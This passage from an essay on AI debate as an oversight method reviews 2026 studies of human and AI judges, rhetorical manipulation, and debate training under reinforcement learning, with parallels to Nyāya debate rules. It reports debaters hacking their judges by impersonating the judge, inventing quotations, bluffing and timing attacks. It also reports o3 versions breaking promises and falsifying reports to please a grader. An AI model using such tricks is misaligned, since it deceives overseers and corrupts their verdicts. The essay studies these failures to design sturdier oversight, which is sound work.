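Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the culprit. On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would normally win half its debates would win about 59% when it used such a style. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to show whether some styles work better than others.

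Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried each one on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The figure of 8.6 points therefore describes tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge, so it is a poor estimate for ordinary debates but perhaps a fair one for a debater that has learned which tricks work.

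The opponent's speeches also stayed the same as in the version without manipulation, so no opponent pointed out a trick. The experiment therefore mainly shows how well judges resist rhetoric without help, though Liu and colleagues suggest that rhetoric can sway people even when the other side can respond. An opponent who said "that is a false choice" might have reduced the effect.

Judges needed help spotting manipulation. Only 30% could say which side had used a manipulative style, and 11% could name the style. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But they identified that side after giving their verdict, and people who have just voted against a speaker may be quicker to call that speaker biased.

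Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. This difference is larger than any of the four styles produced. However, Liu and colleagues fixed the speaking order within each story, and the debater accusing the culprit went first in only two of the four. Those two stories may have been easier. Together, the figures imply that judges were right only about 52% of the time, little better than guessing.

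### When debate corrected people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported a more hopeful result about human judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false version was that the government supported research into such flights and then concluded they were not viable.

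1. Participants said what they believed about the general subject, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.
2. They chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which defended one statement in three short turns.
4. They chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

Asking people a question both before and after a debate shows whether the debate changed their minds or they already knew the answer. The project collected 507 human judgments, but the main result comes from the 92 people who judged a debate alone and answered both times. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong.

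Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. Accuracy began below 50% because the false statements fitted a misconception that about half the participants held. That group's accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose wrongly. With only 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than chance. Corrections far outnumbered new mistakes, which is stronger evidence that the arguments favoured the truth.

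*Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyzed earlier experiments on overseeing AI and found that they probably succeeded partly because the human evaluators knew things the models did not. Any such advantage for human judges shrinks as models learn more.

### How both studies can be right

Carro and colleagues asked whether judges were more accurate after a debate than before it, while Liu and colleagues asked whether a change of style changed the verdict. Debate can improve accuracy on average even if style affects verdicts.

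Suppose judges pick the right side 57.6% of the time when both debaters argue plainly, and a manipulative style raises a debater's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points. These figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration. If only the honest debater uses the style, judges are right about 66% of the time. If only the dishonest debater uses it, they are right 49% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, the average is still 57.6%.

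Both experiments had something like this balance. Liu and colleagues gave the manipulations to each side equally often. Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model and told neither to manipulate the judge, so any persuasive habits probably helped both sides about equally. An overseer cannot count on this balance, because a debater with a false answer often has more to gain from a trick.

### Weaker AI judges

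Carro and colleagues also tested eight AI models as judges on the same questions. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not instruct them to hold a particular belief.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
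| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions, so debate gave them little new information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change the judge's existing belief.

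The small models had a simpler weakness in that they tended to favor whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. A debater that could choose to speak first would often win even when it was wrong. Presenting each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, reveals this bias, and an overseer could ignore any verdict that changes with the order.

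A stronger judge reduces such biases without eliminating them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that changing the order of two answers reversed 32% of a small Qwen model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the verdicts of stronger MiniMax models. Harmless padding also swayed the stronger judges, but less than it swayed the Qwen model.

### Why a jury might be harder to fool

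Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues summarise. When debaters break a question into smaller ones, a dishonest debater can steer toward one that the judge tends to get wrong. A jury whose members make different mistakes may leave the debater fewer such questions to exploit.

In a hypothetical example not taken from Voudouris, Witte and Akata, a debater can steer toward any of 1,000 final questions, and each judge gets 5% of them wrong. With one judge, the debater has 50 questions to exploit. If three judges err independently and decide by majority, about seven remain, and with seven such judges, probably none do. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, the debater still has 50, however many judges there are.

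AI judges often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of a Qwen3 model on one benchmark, where 1 would mean identical errors. The errors of MiniMax models were somewhat less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71. Even juries drawn from different model families did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

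*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how correlated errors limit a panel of judges. For *K* judges with error rate *ε* and an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is *ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]/*K*. With no correlation, seven judges have one-seventh the variance of a single judge. With a correlation of 0.95, they are equivalent to about 1.04 independent judges. In the paper's experiments, the best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

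People seem to gain a little more from voting. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from participants who had separately judged the same debate. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of this improvement came from the debate, not the voting. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If they erred independently, a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time, close to what the researchers found. Voting therefore added perhaps four points, and weighting votes by confidence added about three more. The voting results come from an analysis of existing answers, so no jury actually met and voted.

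People who felt surer after a debate were more often right, so their confidence was useful. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, 75% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were correct, compared with 61% of all verdicts, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Weighting verdicts by confidence would be riskier after consultancy, which raised confidence without improving accuracy. It would also be riskier with AI judges that hold a false belief. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold one, the models were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

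### When judges confer

Discussing a debate did not improve human verdicts. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person deliberated with two AI models, any gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

AI judges showed more clearly how discussion can go wrong. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to begin with a true belief and others with a false one, then put them in panels of three or seven. Some panels used only Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels used five models and gave the judges different demographic backgrounds. The table covers judges who were in the minority after the debate and were free to keep disagreeing.

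| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When every judge on a panel was the same model, a correct minority changed its answer more often than a mistaken minority did, even though the correct judges were more confident. This could be chance in the three-judge panels, but the difference between single-model and mixed panels of seven is well supported. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the single-model panels' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

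Requiring three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. More than half the judges in the minority switched sides. A judge under pressure to agree has a reason to follow the majority whether or not it is right.

These results give some support to diverse juries, but they do not show what kind of diversity matters, because the mixed panels differed in both model and background. Carro and colleagues also did not test independent voting by mixed panels. Their debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for questions that most of the jury would get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider that search the crucial test, since a jury that is usually right may still have a weakness that a strong debater can find.

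For now, it seems sensible to collect each judge's verdict before any discussion. If the judges then discuss the case, an overseer can see who changed sides and look more closely at cases where a confident minority gave in.

### Helping a judge do better

Some of judges' mistakes have simple remedies. Michael and colleagues found that people often ended debates too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. They suggested making judges wait at least one more round in either case, or paying them more for being right. In two of the failed debates that Kenton and colleagues reviewed, the dishonest debater led an inattentive AI judge to focus on only part of the question. Asking the judge to repeat the whole question before deciding might prevent that.

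Liu and colleagues propose checklists like those that legal scholars have recommended for courtroom judges. Before deciding, a judge would consider the evidence for each claim, the logic of each argument and how well each side had answered the other. They did not test this, but explanations written by 242 of their participants suggest that it might help. People who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The physical evidence in these stories may have pointed to the culprit, though, so advice to focus on it might not help with other kinds of questions.

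Vācaspati expected judges to ask questions too. When a debater accused his opponent of a trick, the judges could ask the accuser what kind of trick it was, and he had to know. This would suit AI debate, because a vague charge of manipulation is easy to make and hard to check. A debater who has to name the trick also tells the judge what to look for.

Developers can train AI judges directly. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a new version of the 2018 picture experiment. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less reliable as the AI agent grew more capable, while debate did not. But debate was barely better than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the picture. Once the judge had trained against the agents it faced, consultancy worked about as well as debate, so in this simple task, training the judge largely removed the need for a second debater.

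Improving the judge has limits, though. Khan and colleagues examined the verdicts that people got wrong in debates and found that inattentive judges caused some of the errors, but the honest debater caused most of them, often by choosing poor quotations from the hidden story. A more careful judge could not have used a quotation that the honest debater never supplied. Human judges also differed less from one another in debates than in consultancies, which suggests that the choice of judge matters less when there is a capable opponent.

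## Does training to win teach honesty or sophistry?

Training a debater on a judge's verdicts rewards it for whatever persuades that judge, even a well-chosen one. Irving and colleagues expected such training to favour true answers, because an opponent would expose false ones. The Caraka-saṃhitā's advice on ignorant audiences suggests the opposite when the judge is weak. Researchers can test these expectations by training debaters to win and checking whether their answers improve.

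Few debate experiments in 2023 and 2024 trained models on the judges' verdicts. One exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Its debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment could show how well judges chose between two answers, but not whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### Training with no opponent

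In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers rewarded a model with 4 billion parameters for solutions that an AI judge accepted, with no opponent to challenge them. On 1,319 school-level mathematics problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's errors hardly changed.

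In one analysis, a copy of the same model acted as judge. Before training, it accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Afterwards, it still accepted 96% of right answers, but also 91% of wrong ones, so the difference between the two rates shrank from 31 points to 6. Training depends on that difference, because a model learns to prefer right answers only if they are rewarded more than wrong ones.

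A mixed jury would not have prevented this, because the judges shared weaknesses that the model had learned to exploit. After one round of training, three judges from different model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not unanimously accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted.

### Adding a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, used mathematics problems similar to those in a difficult American school competition.

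1. A debater called Alice writes a solution and a final answer.
2. A critic called Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. In some runs, Alice writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's original answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
5. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of the eight verdicts in her favour. Bob's reward is 1 − *r*.

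A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debating roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Both models date from 2025. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The debating model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without a critic and, separately, with the true answers as the reward. When they trained Alice on the judge's verdicts, they used the true answers only to measure progress. The table gives results on problems the model had not trained on.

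| Training condition | Peak accuracy | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers as reward | 77.3% | Accuracy held steady |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

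The researchers consider the steadiness after the peak more important. A developer without correct answers to check against cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so cannot stop training at the right moment. But slower training might explain part of this steadiness. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Either change could have delayed judge hacking even without Bob.

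### Measuring the judge's reliability

An accuracy figure can hide a judge's decline when most answers are right. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *FN* the right answers it rejects, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects and *FP* the wrong answers it accepts. Then:

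MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 72 of the right answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones is correct 92% of the time and has an MCC of 0.78. Suppose Alice then learns to fool the judge, who now accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The judge is still correct 79% of the time, but the MCC drops to 0.34.

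In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when Alice had no critic, even as her reward rose. When she had a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

### What the debaters learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to impersonate the judge and Bob, who was not taking part. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also asserted answers very confidently and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

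One problem concerned a secretary who receives letters 1 to 9 in order, each placed on top of the pile, and always types the top one. A colleague at lunch knows only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The task was to count the possible orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. Alice reasoned that each of the first seven letters either remains or does not, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. She assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may already have typed it, or may receive it after typing some of the older letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. Alice's solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws" and several approving comments in the judge's voice. The judge repeated her argument and accepted the answer.

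This resembles the Caraka-saṃhitā's advice that a physician should announce his opponent's defeat whether or not it has happened. The parallel is an inference, but in both cases the speaker declares the verdict and hopes a weak audience will adopt it.

When Alice had a critic, she no longer wrote in other people's voices, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob changed more. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. He learned to point out steps Alice had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles occasionally won him a vote but seldom a majority.

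Bob's best objections gave the judge something it could check. In one problem, Alice had to minimise an expression that depended on the sum of three positive numbers whose product was 1. She showed that the sum could not be less than about 3.62 and then assumed it could equal 3.62. Bob objected that this value was impossible. The judge worked out that the three numbers would have to be equal at that value, so each would be 1 and their sum would be 3, not 3.62. In another debate, Bob objected to a correct solution by raising a case that Alice had properly ruled out. The judge redid the algebra and rejected his objection.

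In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the honesty of Bob, the critic, hardly matters because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training and discards the rest of the debate. They want Bob to be like a highly motivated defence lawyer who attacks the solution whether or not it is right. They concede that he fell short of this, since many of his critiques relied on capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

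Their argument is weaker when the same model plays both Alice and Bob, as it did here. The developer can discard Bob's speeches, but the model that answers as Alice has also learned from making them. Alice's first answers showed no sign of Bob's bluster, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers tested only mathematics.

### Keeping the critic brief

The good results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The final experiments set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob more the further he exceeded them. He could still reason privately at any length.

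Bob has an advantage partly because he sees Alice's solution before he writes. He can choose whichever attack suits it, while she has to prepare for every possible critique. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some benefit in this, since it forces Alice to give an overwhelmingly convincing solution. But if Bob can defeat any solution, Alice has no reason to find the right one.

The limit also has a drawback, because a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues found similar results at all three lengths, but Bob became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated the game. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the designers restrict the players.

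### When a rebuttal helps

Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches made no difference to untrained debates. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in a rebuttal with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone.

Bob exploited this judge with what the researchers call "audacious bluffs", routinely inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. The judge often believed him. Adding a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she achieved with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

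The rebuttals were not especially well reasoned. Alice used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had arguments from both sides. In one debate, Bob vaguely told the judge to examine a derivative that was correct. Alice restated the calculation, and the judge accepted her answer.

Invented quotations should be among the easiest tricks to stop, since software can check whether the quoted words appear in Alice's solution. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used software that marked genuine quotations so that invented ones could be spotted. Kenton and colleagues did not combine such a check with training, so nobody knows what Bob would have tried instead.

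### Numbered steps and other failures

Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without a critic. They asked Alice to write her solution as numbered steps, each under a character limit, so the judge could check small pieces. Her accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

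The Nyāya five-member argument also requires speakers to divide their reasoning into parts. The failure of Alice's numbered steps suggests that a required form offers little protection if no opponent examines the parts. The comparison is loose, because a Nyāya proof must also include an example the audience already accepts, and Alice's steps had no equivalent.

In another attempt, the judge chose the better of two solutions. Alice learned to hack this judge even faster, because it often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or that used a critic that did not learn, did no better than training without a critic. The result for draws is discouraging for overseers who want to use Dharmakīrti's rule that sometimes nobody wins, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a preliminary run of one design.

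### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and also found that answers improved. However, their critic learned to condemn both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When given two turns, the critic learned to approve the solution first and attack it in the last speech, when Alice's counterpart could no longer reply.

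Answers can improve even while verdicts get worse. Suppose the critic's bluster leads the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Most right answers are rejected, but they are still accepted three times as often as wrong ones, so training continues to favour them. A developer could use this judge for training but would be unwise to trust its verdict on any particular answer. When Alice hacks the judge, however, wrong answers earn nearly as much reward as right ones, so she has little reason to solve the problem.

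Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments, to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and did not need such a limit. Kenton and colleagues' tight limit on critiques probably also matters, since Bob won so easily without it.

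In another 2026 study, Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on oversight, imitated training without changing any model. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then selected the speeches that did best with the judge. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N* candidates, the chance that it is the best of *n* random draws is (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. With 50 candidates and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection, up from 2% with one draw. A larger *n* therefore selects more strongly for speeches that please the judge.

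The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 problems involved programming, grid puzzles or formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. For proofs, giving the first debater more time to think worked better than debate.

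Selecting the most persuasive critiques helped almost no more than using an ordinary critic. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques usually helped much more. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic has to learn alongside Alice. But Arcadia Alignment selected solutions separately for each problem, so a debater could not reuse a successful trick on the next one. In reinforcement learning, a debater can reuse tricks, and Alice has time to learn how to get past a critic that never changes.

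Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that tricks learned in training carry over to new problems. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded according to the true answers improved on those problems but much less on new ones. A model rewarded by the judge kept more of its gains in reward on new problems. The researchers suggest that the judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model trained with a weak judge will carry sophistry over to new problems more easily than knowledge.

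An example from Arcadia Alignment shows that a critique can win without being sound. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. A weak critique failed to find an error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique considered a centre joined to two outer points, where the formula gives 6, and said that the correct value was 4. The judge's confidence dropped to zero. The critique was right that the program was wrong, but its calculation was also wrong, because the correct value is 5. The walker takes one step from the centre to an outer point, one step back, and then an average of three more to reach the other outer point.

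### Pleasing the grader

A model that gives correct answers may care about being correct or about what the judge rewards. If the judge usually rewards correct answers, both kinds of model behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart, although it does not study debate.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded completing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work.

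| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. On harmless choices of programming style, later versions more often chose what the grader preferred over what users or the company preferred, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of programming tasks and mixed on the other two. The researchers cannot rule out that some feature of the invented documents favoured one side.

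In AI debate, the judge grades the debaters. Training might therefore teach Alice to solve problems correctly because this judge, helped by Bob, tends to reward correct solutions. She could behave differently if she came to believe that another judge preferred something else. Kenton and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether debaters are correct for this reason or because of a lasting commitment to the truth, and Højmark and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the first.

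### The reward decides the kind of debate

Kenton and colleagues began most of their debates by telling Bob to be an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost", and to confirm any correct solution. Jayanta might have approved of this instruction, but Bob lost reward whenever he persuaded the judge that Alice was right. In other runs, the researchers told him to give the strongest evidence against her. After training, he behaved the same way under both instructions, attacking her solutions and quibbling over wording.

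The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, sometimes giving herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored the instruction, solved the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. By contrast, when they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him.

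Nyāya commentators distinguished truth-seeking debate from victory-seeking debate partly by the speakers' aims. A human speaker may keep their aim even when a trick would help them win. In these experiments, only the aim that the reward supported lasted, whatever the instructions had been. So an AI debate does not count as truth-seeking in the Nyāya sense just because we call it that. This holds when the reward is strong enough to change behaviour over a long training run. Instructions may matter more when debaters aren't trained on the verdict. Carro and colleagues told their untrained debaters that winning was the primary objective and encouraged persuasive rhetoric, yet people who read those debates became more accurate.

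An overseer could try to change the reward so that Bob gains by telling the truth. Kenton and colleagues tested two such rewards, both calculated from the true answers, while keeping Alice fixed. When they rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could evidently learn to recognise the truth, but had trouble getting a noisy or stubborn judge to accept it. The second reward is close to Dharmakīrti's definition of victory, under which a debater wins by correcting a misunderstanding in others.

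Both rewards also require the true answer, which an overseer usually lacks, whereas the limit on the length of critiques can be applied without it. The limit removes one of Bob's means without changing his aim. The Nyāya-sūtra also separates truth-seeking debate from the other kinds by restricting the means debaters may use.

### Beyond checkable answers

With mathematics questions, Kenton and colleagues could tell when the judge was wrong. The judge also had an unusual advantage, because a calculation can settle many disputes. In a debate about whether a policy is fair or a research plan is promising, the judge may have no comparable check, so flattery and confident language could be much harder to tell from good reasons.

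The experiments also measured only final answers, so Alice could reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still count as correct. If Bob found a fault in her reasoning, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to learn whether the fault had changed the answer. This makes judging harder than in the debates Irving and colleagues imagined, where finding one false step would be enough. But an overseer who wants to rely on a proof or a safety argument needs the reasoning to be right as well.

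The standard judge was not very weak either, since it could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, and Alice never got much more than eight percentage points ahead of it in the debate runs. Alice and the judge came from the same family of models and had probably learned from similar data. A person overseeing a far more capable system would face a larger gap and might make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that people and small AI models responded differently to the same debates, which is another reason to be cautious about replacing one with the other.

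Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to move to tasks without clear answers. They suggest training small models and using a more powerful AI judge, which plays no part in the training, as a substitute for the truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not tricks that fool both. The 117 answers that won over three previously unconvinced judges show that training can produce tricks that fool several judges, even when it isn't designed to.

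## Which grounds of defeat can a weaker judge enforce?

Some rules against sophistry are much easier for a weak judge to apply than others. A judge who can't follow a proof can still compare two pieces of text and see that one debater has attributed to the other something they didn't say. Training can teach a debater tricks that fool several judges, but persuasion can't change whether the texts match.

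The classification below sorts grounds of defeat by what a judge must know to apply them. It is an inference from Gautama's definitions and Vātsyāyana's examples; neither the Nyāya authors nor AI researchers seem to have sorted the grounds this way. It leads to a proposed rule about quotations that no published experiment on AI debate appears to have tested.

### What the judge has to know

The table sorts the twenty-two grounds in Gautama's *Nyayasutras*.

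| What the judge needs | Grounds of defeat |
|---|---|
| Only the transcript | Damaging, shifting or disowning the thesis (1, 2, 4); shifting the reason (5); wrong order, missing part, surplus part (10–12); repetition (13); failure to answer (16); evasion (17); admitting the charge (18) |
| To know whether they have understood | Meaningless speech (7); unintelligibility (8); incoherence (9); failure to restate (14); failure to understand (15) |
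| Knowledge of the subject | Contradicting the thesis (3); irrelevance (6); inconsistency with doctrine (21); bogus reason (22) |
| Whatever the alleged fault requires | Overlooking a fault (19); false accusation (20) |

A judge can enforce half the grounds from the transcript alone, although the line between these and the rest isn't sharp. For example, Vātsyāyana says a debater commits repetition by saying that sound is non-eternal and then that intonation is liable to destruction. A search for repeated words would miss this, and the judge has to know that intonation belongs to sound. Some of the faults that are easy to spot will also be rare in AI debate. A language model seldom falls silent or leaves on the pretext of an appointment. It is more likely to write a fluent paragraph that does not answer the objection, and noticing that may take knowledge of the subject.

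The second row requires no expertise, because anyone can truthfully say that they don't understand. But a judge who knows little may also fail to understand good arguments. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), one model sets a question and can challenge another model's answer as incorrect or obscure. A panel of uninvolved models votes on the challenge. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide, and if they can't, the researchers drop the case. Dropping the case protects an answerer from losing just because nobody could tell whether the answer was obscure.

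A false accusation is as hard to detect as the fault it alleges. If a critic says that the answerer has changed the answer, the judge can check the transcript, but to assess a charge that a reason is bogus, the judge has to understand the reason. Vācaspati held that the ground of false accusation covers all the parity objections, and a judge can't identify one of those without knowing which likenesses matter. A designer who wants to penalize false accusations could therefore begin with those that a judge can settle from the transcript.

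A weaker judge can enforce a rule against misquotation, because software can compare a quotation with the opponent's actual words. Misquotation has no entry of its own in the Nyāya list, though a debater who attacks words the opponent never used would probably lose for false accusation. The duty to restate an argument before attacking it has a similar purpose, but it works only if the assembly has understood the argument well enough to recognise a bad restatement.

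### A van that averages 45 kilometres an hour

An invented debate shows how much depends on the protocol. A van drives 60 kilometres to a depot at 30 kilometres an hour and returns by the same road at 60. The question is its average speed while driving. Alice answers, "The distance is the same each way, so the average speed is halfway between 30 and 60, which is 45." She is wrong. The van takes two hours to get there and one to come back, so it covers 120 kilometres in three hours and averages 40.

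Bob, the critic, quotes Alice as writing "the time is the same each way" and objects that this is false because the outward journey takes twice as long. He has found the real flaw, since the halfway figure is correct only if the van spends equal time at each speed. But Alice wrote about distance, and she points out in her reply that Bob invented the quotation.

In a free judgment, the judge decides only whether the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues used this protocol in their 2026 training experiments and told the judge to ignore persuasive language. A judge who can work out the van's speed would reject 45 whatever Bob had said, but one who can't might side with Alice because she caught Bob in a falsehood.

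A judge who rules ground by ground decides on each alleged fault separately. Similarly, the adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) considers each challenge with its reply and finds the challenge valid, the reply valid or the matter unresolved. In the van debate, a judge of any ability can find that Bob made a false accusation about Alice's words, but only a judge who understands average speeds can find that her reason was bogus.

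Under a quote-or-lose rule, an accuser has to quote the words that contain the fault, and loses if the opponent never wrote them. If Bob alleges an arithmetic error in a line his opponent never wrote, he loses, and the judge doesn't have to check the arithmetic.

| Protocol | Judge who can work out the speed | Judge who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Free judgment | Bob wins | Either may win |
| Ruling ground by ground | Both committed a fault | Bob committed a fault; Alice's reason is unresolved |
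| Quote or lose | Bob loses | Bob loses |

The quote-or-lose rule gives the same result whatever the judge knows, but here it leaves Alice's wrong answer unrefuted. If training counted Bob's loss as a win for Alice, it would reward her for answering 45. It would be better to penalise Bob, give Alice no reward and rerun the debate. Bob could then quote her accurately and ask the judge to divide 120 by 3.

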